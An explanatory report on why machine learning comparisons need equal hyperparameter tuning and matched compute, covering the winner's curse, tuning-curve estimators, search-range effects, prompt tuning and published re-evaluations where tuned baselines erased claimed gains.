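# Equal tuning and matched compute when comparing AI methods with their baselines

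## What does a fair comparison with a baseline have to hold equal?

Machine learning researchers usually present a new method by running it on the same task as an existing or simpler one, the baseline. They report both scores and treat the difference as a measure of how much the new idea is worth. That inference holds only if both methods had a similar chance to do well. Researchers have to choose each method's settings, write its code and pay for its computation, and they have more reason to put time and money into their own method than into the one they hope to beat. Equal terms are also hard to arrange because methods differ in what they need, so giving both the same amount of one resource can mean giving them different amounts of another.

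### An invented comparison

Suppose a team wants software that flags messages in which a user asks for help with something harmful. It has 6,000 messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The baseline is logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The proposed method is a small neural network.

Training sets the weights in both the logistic regression and the network. The team has to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. The logistic regression has one that matters, the size of the penalty on large weights. The network has three: the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of units and the number of passes over the data. A configuration is one full choice of these settings, such as a learning rate of 0.001 with 64 units and 10 passes.

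Nobody can work out the best configuration in advance, so the team searches for it. It trains on 4,000 of the messages and splits the rest into a validation set and a test set of 1,000 each. Each trial trains the network with one configuration and scores it on the validation set. After sixty trials, the team keeps the configuration with the highest validation score and scores it once on the test set, where it gets 90% right. The team runs only one trial for the logistic regression, using its software library's default penalty, and gets a test score of 87%. The paper reports a gain of three points, but the experiment cannot show how much of that comes from the network and how much from the fifty-nine extra trials.

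A method's tuning budget is the trials or compute that go into such a search, here sixty against one. Tuning parity means giving every method in a comparison an equivalent chance to be tuned. The catalogue *questionable practices ml* calls tuning baselines less than one's own method "baseline nerfing".

The test set has to stay out of the search because the best validation score from sixty trials is partly luck, an effect called the winner's curse. Only fresh data give an unbiased score. Tuning on the test set can also change how models rank. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that 18 of 40 models changed rank when their configurations were chosen on the test set instead of the validation set.

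Running both methods at identical settings can be unfair. Google's public tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, classifies hyperparameters by the purpose of the experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, and they can include the choice between two methods. Nuisance hyperparameters are those the experimenter must optimise separately for each method to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant throughout, so the conclusions may not hold at other values.

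The guide's example compares two optimizers, the procedures that update a network's weights during training. Nesterov momentum and Adam both have a setting called the learning rate, but the values that work well for each typically differ by several orders of magnitude. A shared value would favour whichever optimizer it suited. Google therefore recommends searching separately for each optimizer and comparing the best trial from each. The more nuisance hyperparameters a team tunes, the less thoroughly it can search each one, so in practice it has to fix some and accept that its conclusions may not hold for other values of them.

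### What one side can receive more of

The most obvious resource to hold equal is the number of tuning trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of the method, and says that comparing a heavily tuned algorithm with one at its defaults measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality. The trials also need a sensible range to search, because a baseline could get the same number of trials as the new method and still never come near its good settings. If the best configuration found lies at the edge of the range, better ones probably lie beyond it.

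A fair comparison must also hold labelled data equal. It is easy to notice when one method trains on 4,000 labelled examples and its rival on 400, but labels in the validation set are easier to overlook. A method advertised as needing no labels may still have a setting that was chosen using several hundred labelled examples.

Methods also differ in training compute, the computation they use while learning. Holding it equal is called compute matching, and researchers first have to agree on what to count. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that build models automatically under a time budget. Two treated the budget as a hard limit on elapsed time. The third, the paper's own system, checked it only when deciding whether to repeat its loop. The same budget therefore allowed different amounts of computation, and readers could see this only from a report of the time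 each system actually used.

Inference compute is the computation needed each time someone uses a method. A system that generates ten answers and takes a vote uses about ten times as much per question as one that generates a single answer of the same length. If the voting system scores higher, the single-answer system might have done as well with ten times the computation used in some other way.

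Human effort is the hardest to count. It includes finding bugs, cleaning data, picking sensible ranges to search and, for language models, rewriting the prompt until it works. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried to equalize this effort in *TabArena*, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data. They used well-known implementations or built new ones in consultation with each model's inventors, and where possible they started from the inventors' own search ranges. In an ordinary paper, the authors know the new method best, but the people who know the baseline best are usually not involved.

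Equal tuning and matched compute don't help if the baseline is the wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a new method for training agents to act safely, which commits fewer safety violations than PPO, a standard training algorithm, run with no safety constraint. We should expect that result however carefully PPO was tuned. A claim about safe methods needs a comparison with other safe methods, including simple rule-based controllers.

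### Better at what point?

Suppose the team with the harmful messages goes back, adds a much larger network to the comparison, and scores all three methods at several stages of tuning. The invented results, in per cent correct on the test set, are these:

| Method | Default settings | Best of 60 trials | Best of 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Small network | 82 | 90 | 91 |
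| Large network | 71 | 86 | 94 |

Each column has a different winner, and each measures something different. The original paper reported a three-point lead for the small network over the logistic regression, 90 to 87, but took the two scores from different columns. The small network leads by two points when both methods get sixty trials, and loses by five when both use default settings.

Comparing methods at their default settings is useful to someone who will install the software and run it once. But defaults come from earlier tuning, and an old library may have had years of it. A good score may therefore be due to the maintainers' tuning as much as to the method.

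A team that knows how much tuning it can do needs to know which method is better after that amount. The answer can change with the number of tuning trials, so a claim that one method is better should state that number, as in "better after 60 trials". Otherwise the claim is too vague to check. Researchers can show how the comparison changes by plotting a tuning curve for each method, which shows the best score the method is expected to reach after each number of trials. The better method changes where two curves cross.

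Scientists often most want to know which method has the higher ceiling, because that depends on the method and not on anyone's budget. No finite search can establish it. The table shows that the large network can reach at least 94, but not what the logistic regression might reach in a range nobody searched. If a method's score stops improving with more trials, that is only moderate reassurance that it has reached its ceiling. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data, with about 200 trials for most pairings of algorithm and dataset. In the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

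Reversals of this kind occur in practice. Erickson and colleagues scored most of their models in three ways: at default settings, after a search over 200 random configurations, and with the predictions of several configurations combined into an ensemble. CatBoost, a method built on decision trees, came first with tuning alone, but TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP moved ahead of it with ensembles. Ensembling is more than extra tuning because it also increases the compute needed at inference, and a user has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth that.

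### The techniques in the later cases

Several cases in later sections come from research on the internal workings of large language models. These models read text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ways of reading and changing activations.

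Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. At some layer, the activation *h* is replaced with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. A common way to get *v* is to average the activations on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of its opposite. The layer and the coefficient are hyperparameters. The obvious baseline is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt.

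A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Training one requires labelled examples but little computation. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, which is enough for a detector, but not that the model uses it.

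A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to reconstruct a model's activations from as few features as it can, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept a person can recognise, and they use the features to build probes and to steer models. Even the choice among SAE designs depends on the tuning budget. Barez and colleagues recommend a design with a fixed number of active features when there is little time to tune, and report that one with learned thresholds reconstructs activations best when there is plenty.

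Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the common recipe as minimising a weighted sum, λ<sub>f</sub>*L*<sub>f</sub> + λ<sub>r</sub>*L*<sub>r</sub>, sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The first loss falls as the model loses the target knowledge, and the second rises if its other abilities get worse. The weights λ set the balance between these aims, so a careless choice can make a reasonable method look ineffective or destructive.

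LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples, using less compute and memory. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000. The rank and the learning rate are both hyperparameters.

### What a false win can cost in safety work

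Safety techniques often give little warning when they fail. Barez and colleagues point out that when a steering vector stops controlling the model, it raises no error. A developer choosing between techniques may therefore have to rely heavily on published comparisons. Unlearning is perhaps the clearest case. According to *ConceptGuard* (2026), it is appealing partly because attackers can get round a model's refusal training, whereas unlearning aims to remove the capability, although current methods may only obscure it. If one unlearning method beats another because it received more tuning, a developer could pick the weaker method and release a model in the belief that the dangerous knowledge is gone.

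Comparisons also affect what researchers choose to work on. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests of kinds absent from the training data. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so it trained them further on chats, which closed about half the gap. Partly because of these results, it made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Badly tuned linear probes might have led the team to keep investing in a tool that did not help with this task, and poorly trained SAEs could have led it to drop a useful one.

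In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers explained that the decision rested on several failed applications and known defects of SAEs, not on this experiment alone. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks still objected that the result was weak evidence about how well SAEs represent concepts, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into readable concepts might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. The reply was that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot, that counts against SAEs as a practical tool.

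## How does unequal tuning produce a win that is not real?

Every tuning trial gives a method another chance to score well, and researchers normally report only the best result. A method with more trials will therefore tend to have a higher reported score, even when it is no better than its rival.

### The best of many trials

Suppose two methods are equally good. If we pick configurations at random, the scores of both methods follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation *s* of 2 points. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a single trial scores *v* or less. The best of *n* independent trials is *v* or less only if all of them are, which has probability *F*(*v*)<sup>n</sup>. That probability shrinks as *n* grows, so the best score tends to rise:

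| Trials | Average height of the best score above the mean | Chance of beating an equally good rival that gets one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 91% |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 98% |

With 50 tuning trials, a method's reported score averages 84.5%, while an equally good baseline with one trial averages 80%. Giving the baseline ten trials would cut the gap from 4.5 points to 1.4. The gains from extra trials shrink quickly, so comparisons are most misleading when the baseline gets almost no tuning.

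The last column of the table does not depend on the scores being normally distributed. With 50 trials against one, there are 51 scores, each equally likely to be the highest, and 50 of them belong to the heavily tuned method, so it wins 50 times out of 51. The size of the gap does depend on *s*, because a method can gain more from a search when its score varies more with its settings.

### Better settings and lucky scores

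A search finds configurations that really are better, but it also tends to pick ones whose measured scores are too high by chance, an effect called the winner's curse.

Suppose that true quality varies between configurations with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and that each measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, roughly what 1,000 validation examples give at 80% accuracy. Together these give the standard deviation of 2 points assumed above, because 1.6² + 1.2² = 2². If both are normally distributed, 1.6²/2², or 64%, of the winner's lead is real on average. So of the 4.5 points gained from 50 trials, about 2.9 are real and 1.6 are luck.

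A fresh test set removes the 1.6 points. The heavily tuned method's score falls to 82.9% on average, while the baseline's stays at 80% because nobody selected its one configuration for scoring well. More test data won't remove the remaining lead of 2.9 points, because the two configurations really do differ by that much. The methods themselves don't, since the baseline had equally good configurations that nobody looked for, and only tuning the baseline can remove this part of the lead.

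*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes a similar calculation for Chatbot Arena, which rates language models from users' votes between pairs of answers. If a company tests *N* variants of a model and keeps only the one with the highest rating, the paper estimates the expected uplift as √(σ<sub>true</sub>² + σ<sub>noise</sub>²) × √(2 ln *N*). More votes shrink the noise towards zero but leave the true differences between variants. With no noise, 50 variants and a true standard deviation of 20 rating points, the estimate is about 56 points. The factor √(2 ln *N*) is too high for small *N*, though. For 50 variants it is 2.80 and the exact value is 2.25, so 45 points would be closer. The uplift that remains with unlimited votes comes from the chosen variant being better, so it isn't a measurement error, although the paper calls all of the uplift bias. It is still unfair to a competitor who tested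 one variant.

The winner's curse gets worse as the number of candidates rises. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) adds that it can build up over a series of choices even when each one contributes very little. This can happen when a researcher picks an architecture, then a learning rate, then a prompt, all on the same validation set.

Fresh data give an unbiased score for the chosen configuration, but they don't correct a bad choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a search ends with a worse choice than it had earlier. They reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test scores. For each run, they compared the final choice's test error with the lowest test error of any configuration that had held the best validation score during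 the search. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which none of these leading configurations improved on the first by more than 0.001, on metrics that mostly run from 0 to 1.

In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice was the best leader so far. In about 10%, it was worse on the test data than the configuration the search had started from. The frequency of such losses varied a lot between collections, from almost none in one to more than half the runs in others. More trials therefore usually help or do no harm, but they do not guarantee a better configuration.

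The winner's curse can also return when many teams use the same test set, even if each scores its model only once, because a leaderboard picks out the highest score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. In their snapshot of 173 models, two shared first place with 79.2%, which they estimate is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

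Xu and colleagues estimated the excess by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks, ranking the models again on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. They checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

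### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a method's expected best score against the number of trials. Measuring it directly would require repeating the whole search many times at every budget, which would take a great deal of compute.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that one random search is enough to estimate the curve. Run *N* trials and sort their scores in ascending order, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>N</sub>. The estimated average best of *n* trials is

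Σ *v*<sub>i</sub> [(*i*/*N*)<sup>n</sup> − ((*i*−1)/*N*)<sup>n</sup>]

Here *i*/*N* estimates the chance that one trial scores *v*<sub>i</sub> or less, so (*i*/*N*)<sup>n</sup> estimates the chance that all *n* trials do. Subtracting the same quantity for the next score down gives the estimated chance that the best score is exactly *v*<sub>i</sub>. This is equivalent to drawing *n* scores from the list at random with replacement.

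Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. A draw can pick the same score twice, which wastes a trial. They gave an unbiased alternative that averages the best score over every possible set of *n* different trials:

Σ *v*<sub>i</sub> C(*i*−1, *n*−1) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* trials from *N*. *v*<sub>i</sub> is the highest score in C(*i*−1, *n*−1) of those choices, because the other *n*−1 scores must come from the *i*−1 below it.

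Take four trials that scored 70, 72, 75 and 80. For *n* = 2, the formula from Dodge and colleagues gives the four scores weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the answer is 76.3. The unbiased formula gives them weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the answer is 77.0. The full curves are:

| Trials (*n*) | Dodge and colleagues | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.25 | 74.25 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
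| 3 | 77.5 | 78.75 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 80.0 |

Both curves start at the average score, which is the expected result of one random trial. If a paper compared this method's best score of 80 (bottom right of the table) with a single trial of an identical baseline (top row), the baseline would appear 5.75 points worse on average.

The bias can change which method looks better. Tang and colleagues simulated searches based on real results from two text classifiers, a simple feedforward network and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. With 25 trials, the estimate from Dodge and colleagues wrongly put the feedforward network ahead of the LSTM at the largest budgets.

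The unbiased estimate is not necessarily more reliable, however. When *n* = *N*, it is the highest score observed, which can vary a lot between searches. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), a reply by Dodge's group, found that the unbiased formula picked the wrong one of two models more often than the original did, and continued to recommend the original. The choice matters less when *N* is much larger than *n*, because drawing the same trial twice is then rare. A team that wants to estimate performance for a budget of ten trials would therefore benefit from running many more than ten.

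The curves from Dodge and colleagues also show that rankings change with the budget. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network did with more. They also compared three ways of representing words for a classifier. The simplest was best with less than two hours of computing, a pretrained language model with fixed weights was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that language model was best with ten days.

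Tuning curves normally use validation scores, so they include the winner's curse as well as real improvement. A researcher can remove the luck by still ranking trials by validation score but applying the weights to their test scores. This curve can fall as well as rise, so it would reveal searches like those Schneider and colleagues found, where more trials led to a worse choice.

The curve itself is also only an estimate. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the data on the two text classifiers. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the feedforward network after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the formula. In the other, it never did. A reader could not have told from either set of curves that 25 trials were too few to decide.

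The bootstrap, the usual way to add error bars, works badly here. It resamples the scores, so it can never produce one higher than the best observed. When Tang and colleagues tried it with 50 trials, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20.

Lourie and colleagues instead start with lower and upper bounds on *F*, the probability that one trial scores at or below each value. They raise both bounds to the power *n* to bound the same probability for the best of *n* trials, then find the score at which each bound reaches one half. This gives a band around the median best score, which half of all *n*-trial searches would beat. If scores vary continuously, an 80% band contains the entire true curve of median best score against *n* exactly 80% of the time. They prefer the median to the mean because a band for the mean requires known limits on the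 score and takes more data to narrow.

They suggest calling the evidence for one method strong when the two bands do not overlap over a sizeable part of the curve, and weak when only one band excludes the other method's estimated curve. With 48 trials of each model, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor DeBERTa. The bands need many trials, about 6.25*n* to cover budgets up to *n* at 80% confidence.

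More recent work assumes a shape for the scores. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) reports that performance falls off roughly quadratically around the best configuration, with normally distributed noise, and that this pattern can hold over as much as 57% of the search space. The resulting formula has four parameters, including the average performance of the best possible configuration and the noise from random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a training run's starting weights and data order. Researchers can therefore estimate a method's best average performance separately from its lucky runs, provided that the assumed shape is right and the search range contains the best configuration.

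### The choice of search range

These calculations take the range of settings as given, but researchers choose that too. Suppose a method works well in only 1% of the range a team searches. Fifty random trials then have about a 40% chance of hitting that part at least once. If the team narrows the range tenfold around the good settings, the chance rises above 99%. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limit of their approach, since any method is quick to tune when the range is small enough.

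Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed that the range of settings searched can change a conclusion. They repeated a comparison of optimizers for training VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The original experiment tried a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. On that grid, plain stochastic gradient descent gave higher accuracy than Adam. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's update rule, the gap disappeared.

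The first result was statistically significant, but a significance test doesn't help with this problem. It assesses whether the difference between the settings compared is likely to be due to chance, and it can't show how settings outside the grid would perform.

It is less clear what the second result shows about Adam. Adam divides each update by a running measure of the size of recent gradients, plus ε. Cooper and colleagues ended up searching values of ε between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup>, so large that the rest of the divisor hardly matters. At such values Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum, so it unsurprisingly does about as well. A method whose search range includes its rival as a special case should never lose to it by much after enough tuning. The original claim that SGD is better was still too strong, but the new result doesn't show that dividing by the size of recent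 gradients helps.

To guard against such reversals, they imagine a demon who can choose any search range and random seed but has limited computing time. A procedure is deceptive if the demon could use it to persuade us that one method is better and could also use it to persuade us of the opposite. They defend against this by running a much larger random search, dividing it into groups, and drawing a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this works if the allowed search ranges do not differ too much. The number of groups needed grows with the square root of the demon's computing time.

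In practice they used a looser version, with 200 trials for each optimizer. They drew 10,000 small subsamples and took a majority vote in each. About 79% of the votes went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. That was enough to reject the claim at a 75% agreement threshold, but at 80% they drew no conclusion. The defence protects against contradictory conclusions but does not guarantee that a conclusion is true. It also depends on researchers agreeing which ranges are reasonable, so they still have to justify the range they chose.

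### Tuned prompts for language models

Tuning a language model often means changing its prompt, including the instructions and worked examples. Trying another prompt takes far less compute than training another model, so researchers can easily try many more prompts for one system than for another.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, first simulated two equal systems. Every candidate prompt had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and they scored each one on 500 questions. System B always had three candidates, while system A had between three and fifty. Each system reported its best score on the same questions used to choose the winner.

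| Candidates for system A | Average overstatement of A's score (points) | How often A won | A's share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The last column, calculated for this report, shows the win rates expected if each candidate is equally likely to have the top score, as in the earlier counting argument. The simulated win rates fall just short of these, probably because of ties. All of A's advantage in this simulation was luck, so scoring both winners on new questions would have removed it. Error bars would not have been enough, since in a related simulation with 50 equal candidates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time.

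They then compared tuned prompts with default ones on real models. They used 11 open-weight models and the mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They searched for prompts using either random search or DSPy, an automatic prompt optimizer, with a budget of 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 6.5 million tokens per search, for a total of 176 combinations. They used one set of questions to shortlist prompts and a separate set for the final evaluation.

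The simplest way to report the result is to score the whole shortlist of prompts on the evaluation questions and publish the highest score. Zhang and colleagues compared this with their own method, SIREN, which splits the evaluation questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mixture, and it then averages the results. They checked whether each method led to the right conclusion about whether tuning was better or worse than the default, using a reference value for the weighted mixture to determine the right conclusion.

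| Questions and search | Highest score: right direction | Highest score: average excess (points) | SIREN: right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 21 of 44 | 3.1 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 33 of 44 | 1.4 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 15 of 44 | 1.9 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 40 of 44 | 1.0 | 40 of 44 |

These figures overstate the winner's curse. SIREN weighted prompts almost evenly, so two prompts with 40% and 30% accuracy would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference value was therefore close to the average of the shortlist, while a developer would normally use the best prompt on it. For example, after the smallest random search on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B had a reference value of 21.3%, well below its default score of 32.5%, but its best prompt scored 32.4%. Most of the gap between 21.3% and 32.4% is probably due to real differences in prompt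 quality rather than luck.

Zhang and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they judge each way of reporting against the quantity it is meant to estimate. By that standard, the highest score was too high by 0.22 points on average and gave the right direction in 165 of the 176 cases, the same number as SIREN. So the winner's curse was small in these real searches, although the simulation shows that it can be large when many candidates are about equally good.

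In the same appendix, choosing a prompt on one half of the evaluation questions and scoring it on the other half removed the upward bias. But each half had fewer questions, so the estimates were noisier. They were wrong by 1.28 points on average and gave the right direction in only 126 cases.

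## How often do published gains shrink when the baseline is tuned as well?

When researchers have rerun published comparisons and tuned the baseline too, most of the gains have become much smaller, a few have turned into losses, and some have survived. Nobody knows what share of all published gains would shrink, because researchers tend to rerun the comparisons they already doubt.

### Early re-evaluations

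By 2017, several new networks had beaten the LSTM at predicting the next word of a text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested two of these, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. They gave both networks and the LSTM the same number of weights and used an automatic tuner to choose six or seven hyperparameters for each. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

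The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. A perplexity of 60 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. All the networks have 24 to 28 million weights.

| Network | Best earlier score | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
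| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2, probably because, as Melis and colleagues suggest, the highway network's inventors had already tuned it while developing it. After retraining their best models with different random seeds, they judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable, which is less than the LSTM's 1.4 lead over NAS. On Enwik8, where models predict text one character at a time, the LSTM only tied with the highway network. Both fell slightly short of the highway network's best published score, which came from a model its inventors had trained for about ten times as long.

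A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images that a second network, trained alongside it, can't tell from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested seven kinds of GAN on four image datasets. For each kind on each dataset, they ran 100 random configurations, then retrained the best one 50 times. They found no evidence that any kind consistently beat the "non-saturating" version from the original GAN paper.

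The GANs still differed widely on individual datasets. The score measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. On photographs of celebrities, a later version called WGAN-GP scored 30 against the original's 55, but on handwritten digits it scored 20 against the original's 7. Another version, WGAN, had a better average score than the original on all four datasets, although the margin on the digits was negligible. No GAN was best on every dataset, but someone working with one kind of image still had good reason to prefer some over others.

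Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one picture of a bird returns others of the same species. Many papers in this field reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, gave the contrastive loss and 13 other methods 50 trials each on three datasets, and retrained each method's best configuration ten times. The table shows how often the top search result was correct, in per cent:

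| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Products (SOP) | 73.1 | 76.2 |

The newer methods kept a lead of three or four points on two datasets and had no lead on the third. Tuning explains only part of the change. One widely cited paper had given its own method a stronger pretrained network than it gave the rival methods, and many papers had taken the contrastive loss's score from an old, poor implementation. The re-evaluation was not perfectly even either, because Musgrave and colleagues trained the main network with the same learning rate and the same small batches of images for every method. One newer method, FastAP, did badly with these settings but caught up on the bird dataset when they used larger batches.

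Domain generalisation methods aim to make a classifier work on a kind of data absent from its training, such as sketches when it was trained on photographs. Choosing hyperparameters is hard because there are no validation data from the new domain, and some papers did not explain how they chose them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on all the available domains together, using seven datasets and giving every method 20 random trials for each held-out domain.

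"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" repeated its entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Retraining only the winning configuration would have shown how much its score varies, but not whether the search had been lucky to find it. The paper concludes that carefully implemented ordinary training performs as well as the state of the art on all seven datasets.

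Ordinary training also beat the best published scores on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. That comparison was unfair to the specialised methods, since on two of the four datasets Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work. The comparison within their own study is better evidence because every method used the same network.

### Adversarial training and preference training

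Changes to an image that people barely notice can make a classifier label it wrongly. Adversarial training defends against this by searching for the most damaging small change to each training image and then training on the altered version. Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the original method could match later refinements if they stopped training earlier. Past a certain point, more training improved results on altered training images but worsened them on altered test images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, stopping early cut the error rate on altered test images from 31.1% to 28.4%.

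The length of training takes unusually little compute to tune, because a researcher can save copies of a model during a single run and keep the one that does best on the validation set. A paper that does this for its own method but trains the baseline to the end has tuned only its own method, even if all the other settings are identical. Some of the later refinements might also improve with early stopping, so the result from Rice and colleagues does not mean that they were worthless.

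Tuning cannot remove a difference between methods that comes from their objectives. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, using either PPO or a simpler method called DPO. With PPO, they train a reward model to predict the choices, and then train the language model to get high rewards. DPO skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

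*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers. Suppose people prefer the first answer to the second, and the starting model never gives the third. DPO's loss for this pair depends only on the first two answers, so it reaches its minimum once the second has zero probability, even if the model gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unrated third answer 90% of the time. PPO rules this out because its penalty for moving away from the starting model is infinite for an answer that the starting model never gives. More tuning would not remove this flaw from DPO's loss, although the example does not show how often it matters in practice.

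### Optimizers for pretraining

Most developers use the optimizer AdamW for pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a language model. Researchers have proposed many replacements, and typically claim that these optimizers train a model to the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

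"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" reports that many earlier papers had used a weak baseline, AdamW with the settings published for the 2020 model GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for its replacements. The best settings also differed between optimizers. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion.

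Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They started from settings close to those in its original paper, then tried every value on a grid for one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change did so. This method can miss improvements that require changing two settings together, but it is far more thorough than the tuning in most papers.

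They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. Their largest models, with 1.2 billion weights, needed too much compute to tune this way, so they predicted good settings with a formula fitted to the earlier results. They checked the formula by running a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They describe this check only for AdamW, so the other optimizers may have had slightly worse settings on the largest models.

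They measured speed by the amount of training data needed. If AdamW needs 140 billion tokens to reach the loss that another optimizer reaches with 100 billion, the speedup is 1.4. The table compares some of the claims with their results:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Up to 520 million weights | 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |
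| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | not significant | not tested |

The claim for Soap held up best, and its inventors were among the few who had searched separately for good AdamW settings. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal. The comparison was therefore misleading even though the baseline was properly tuned.

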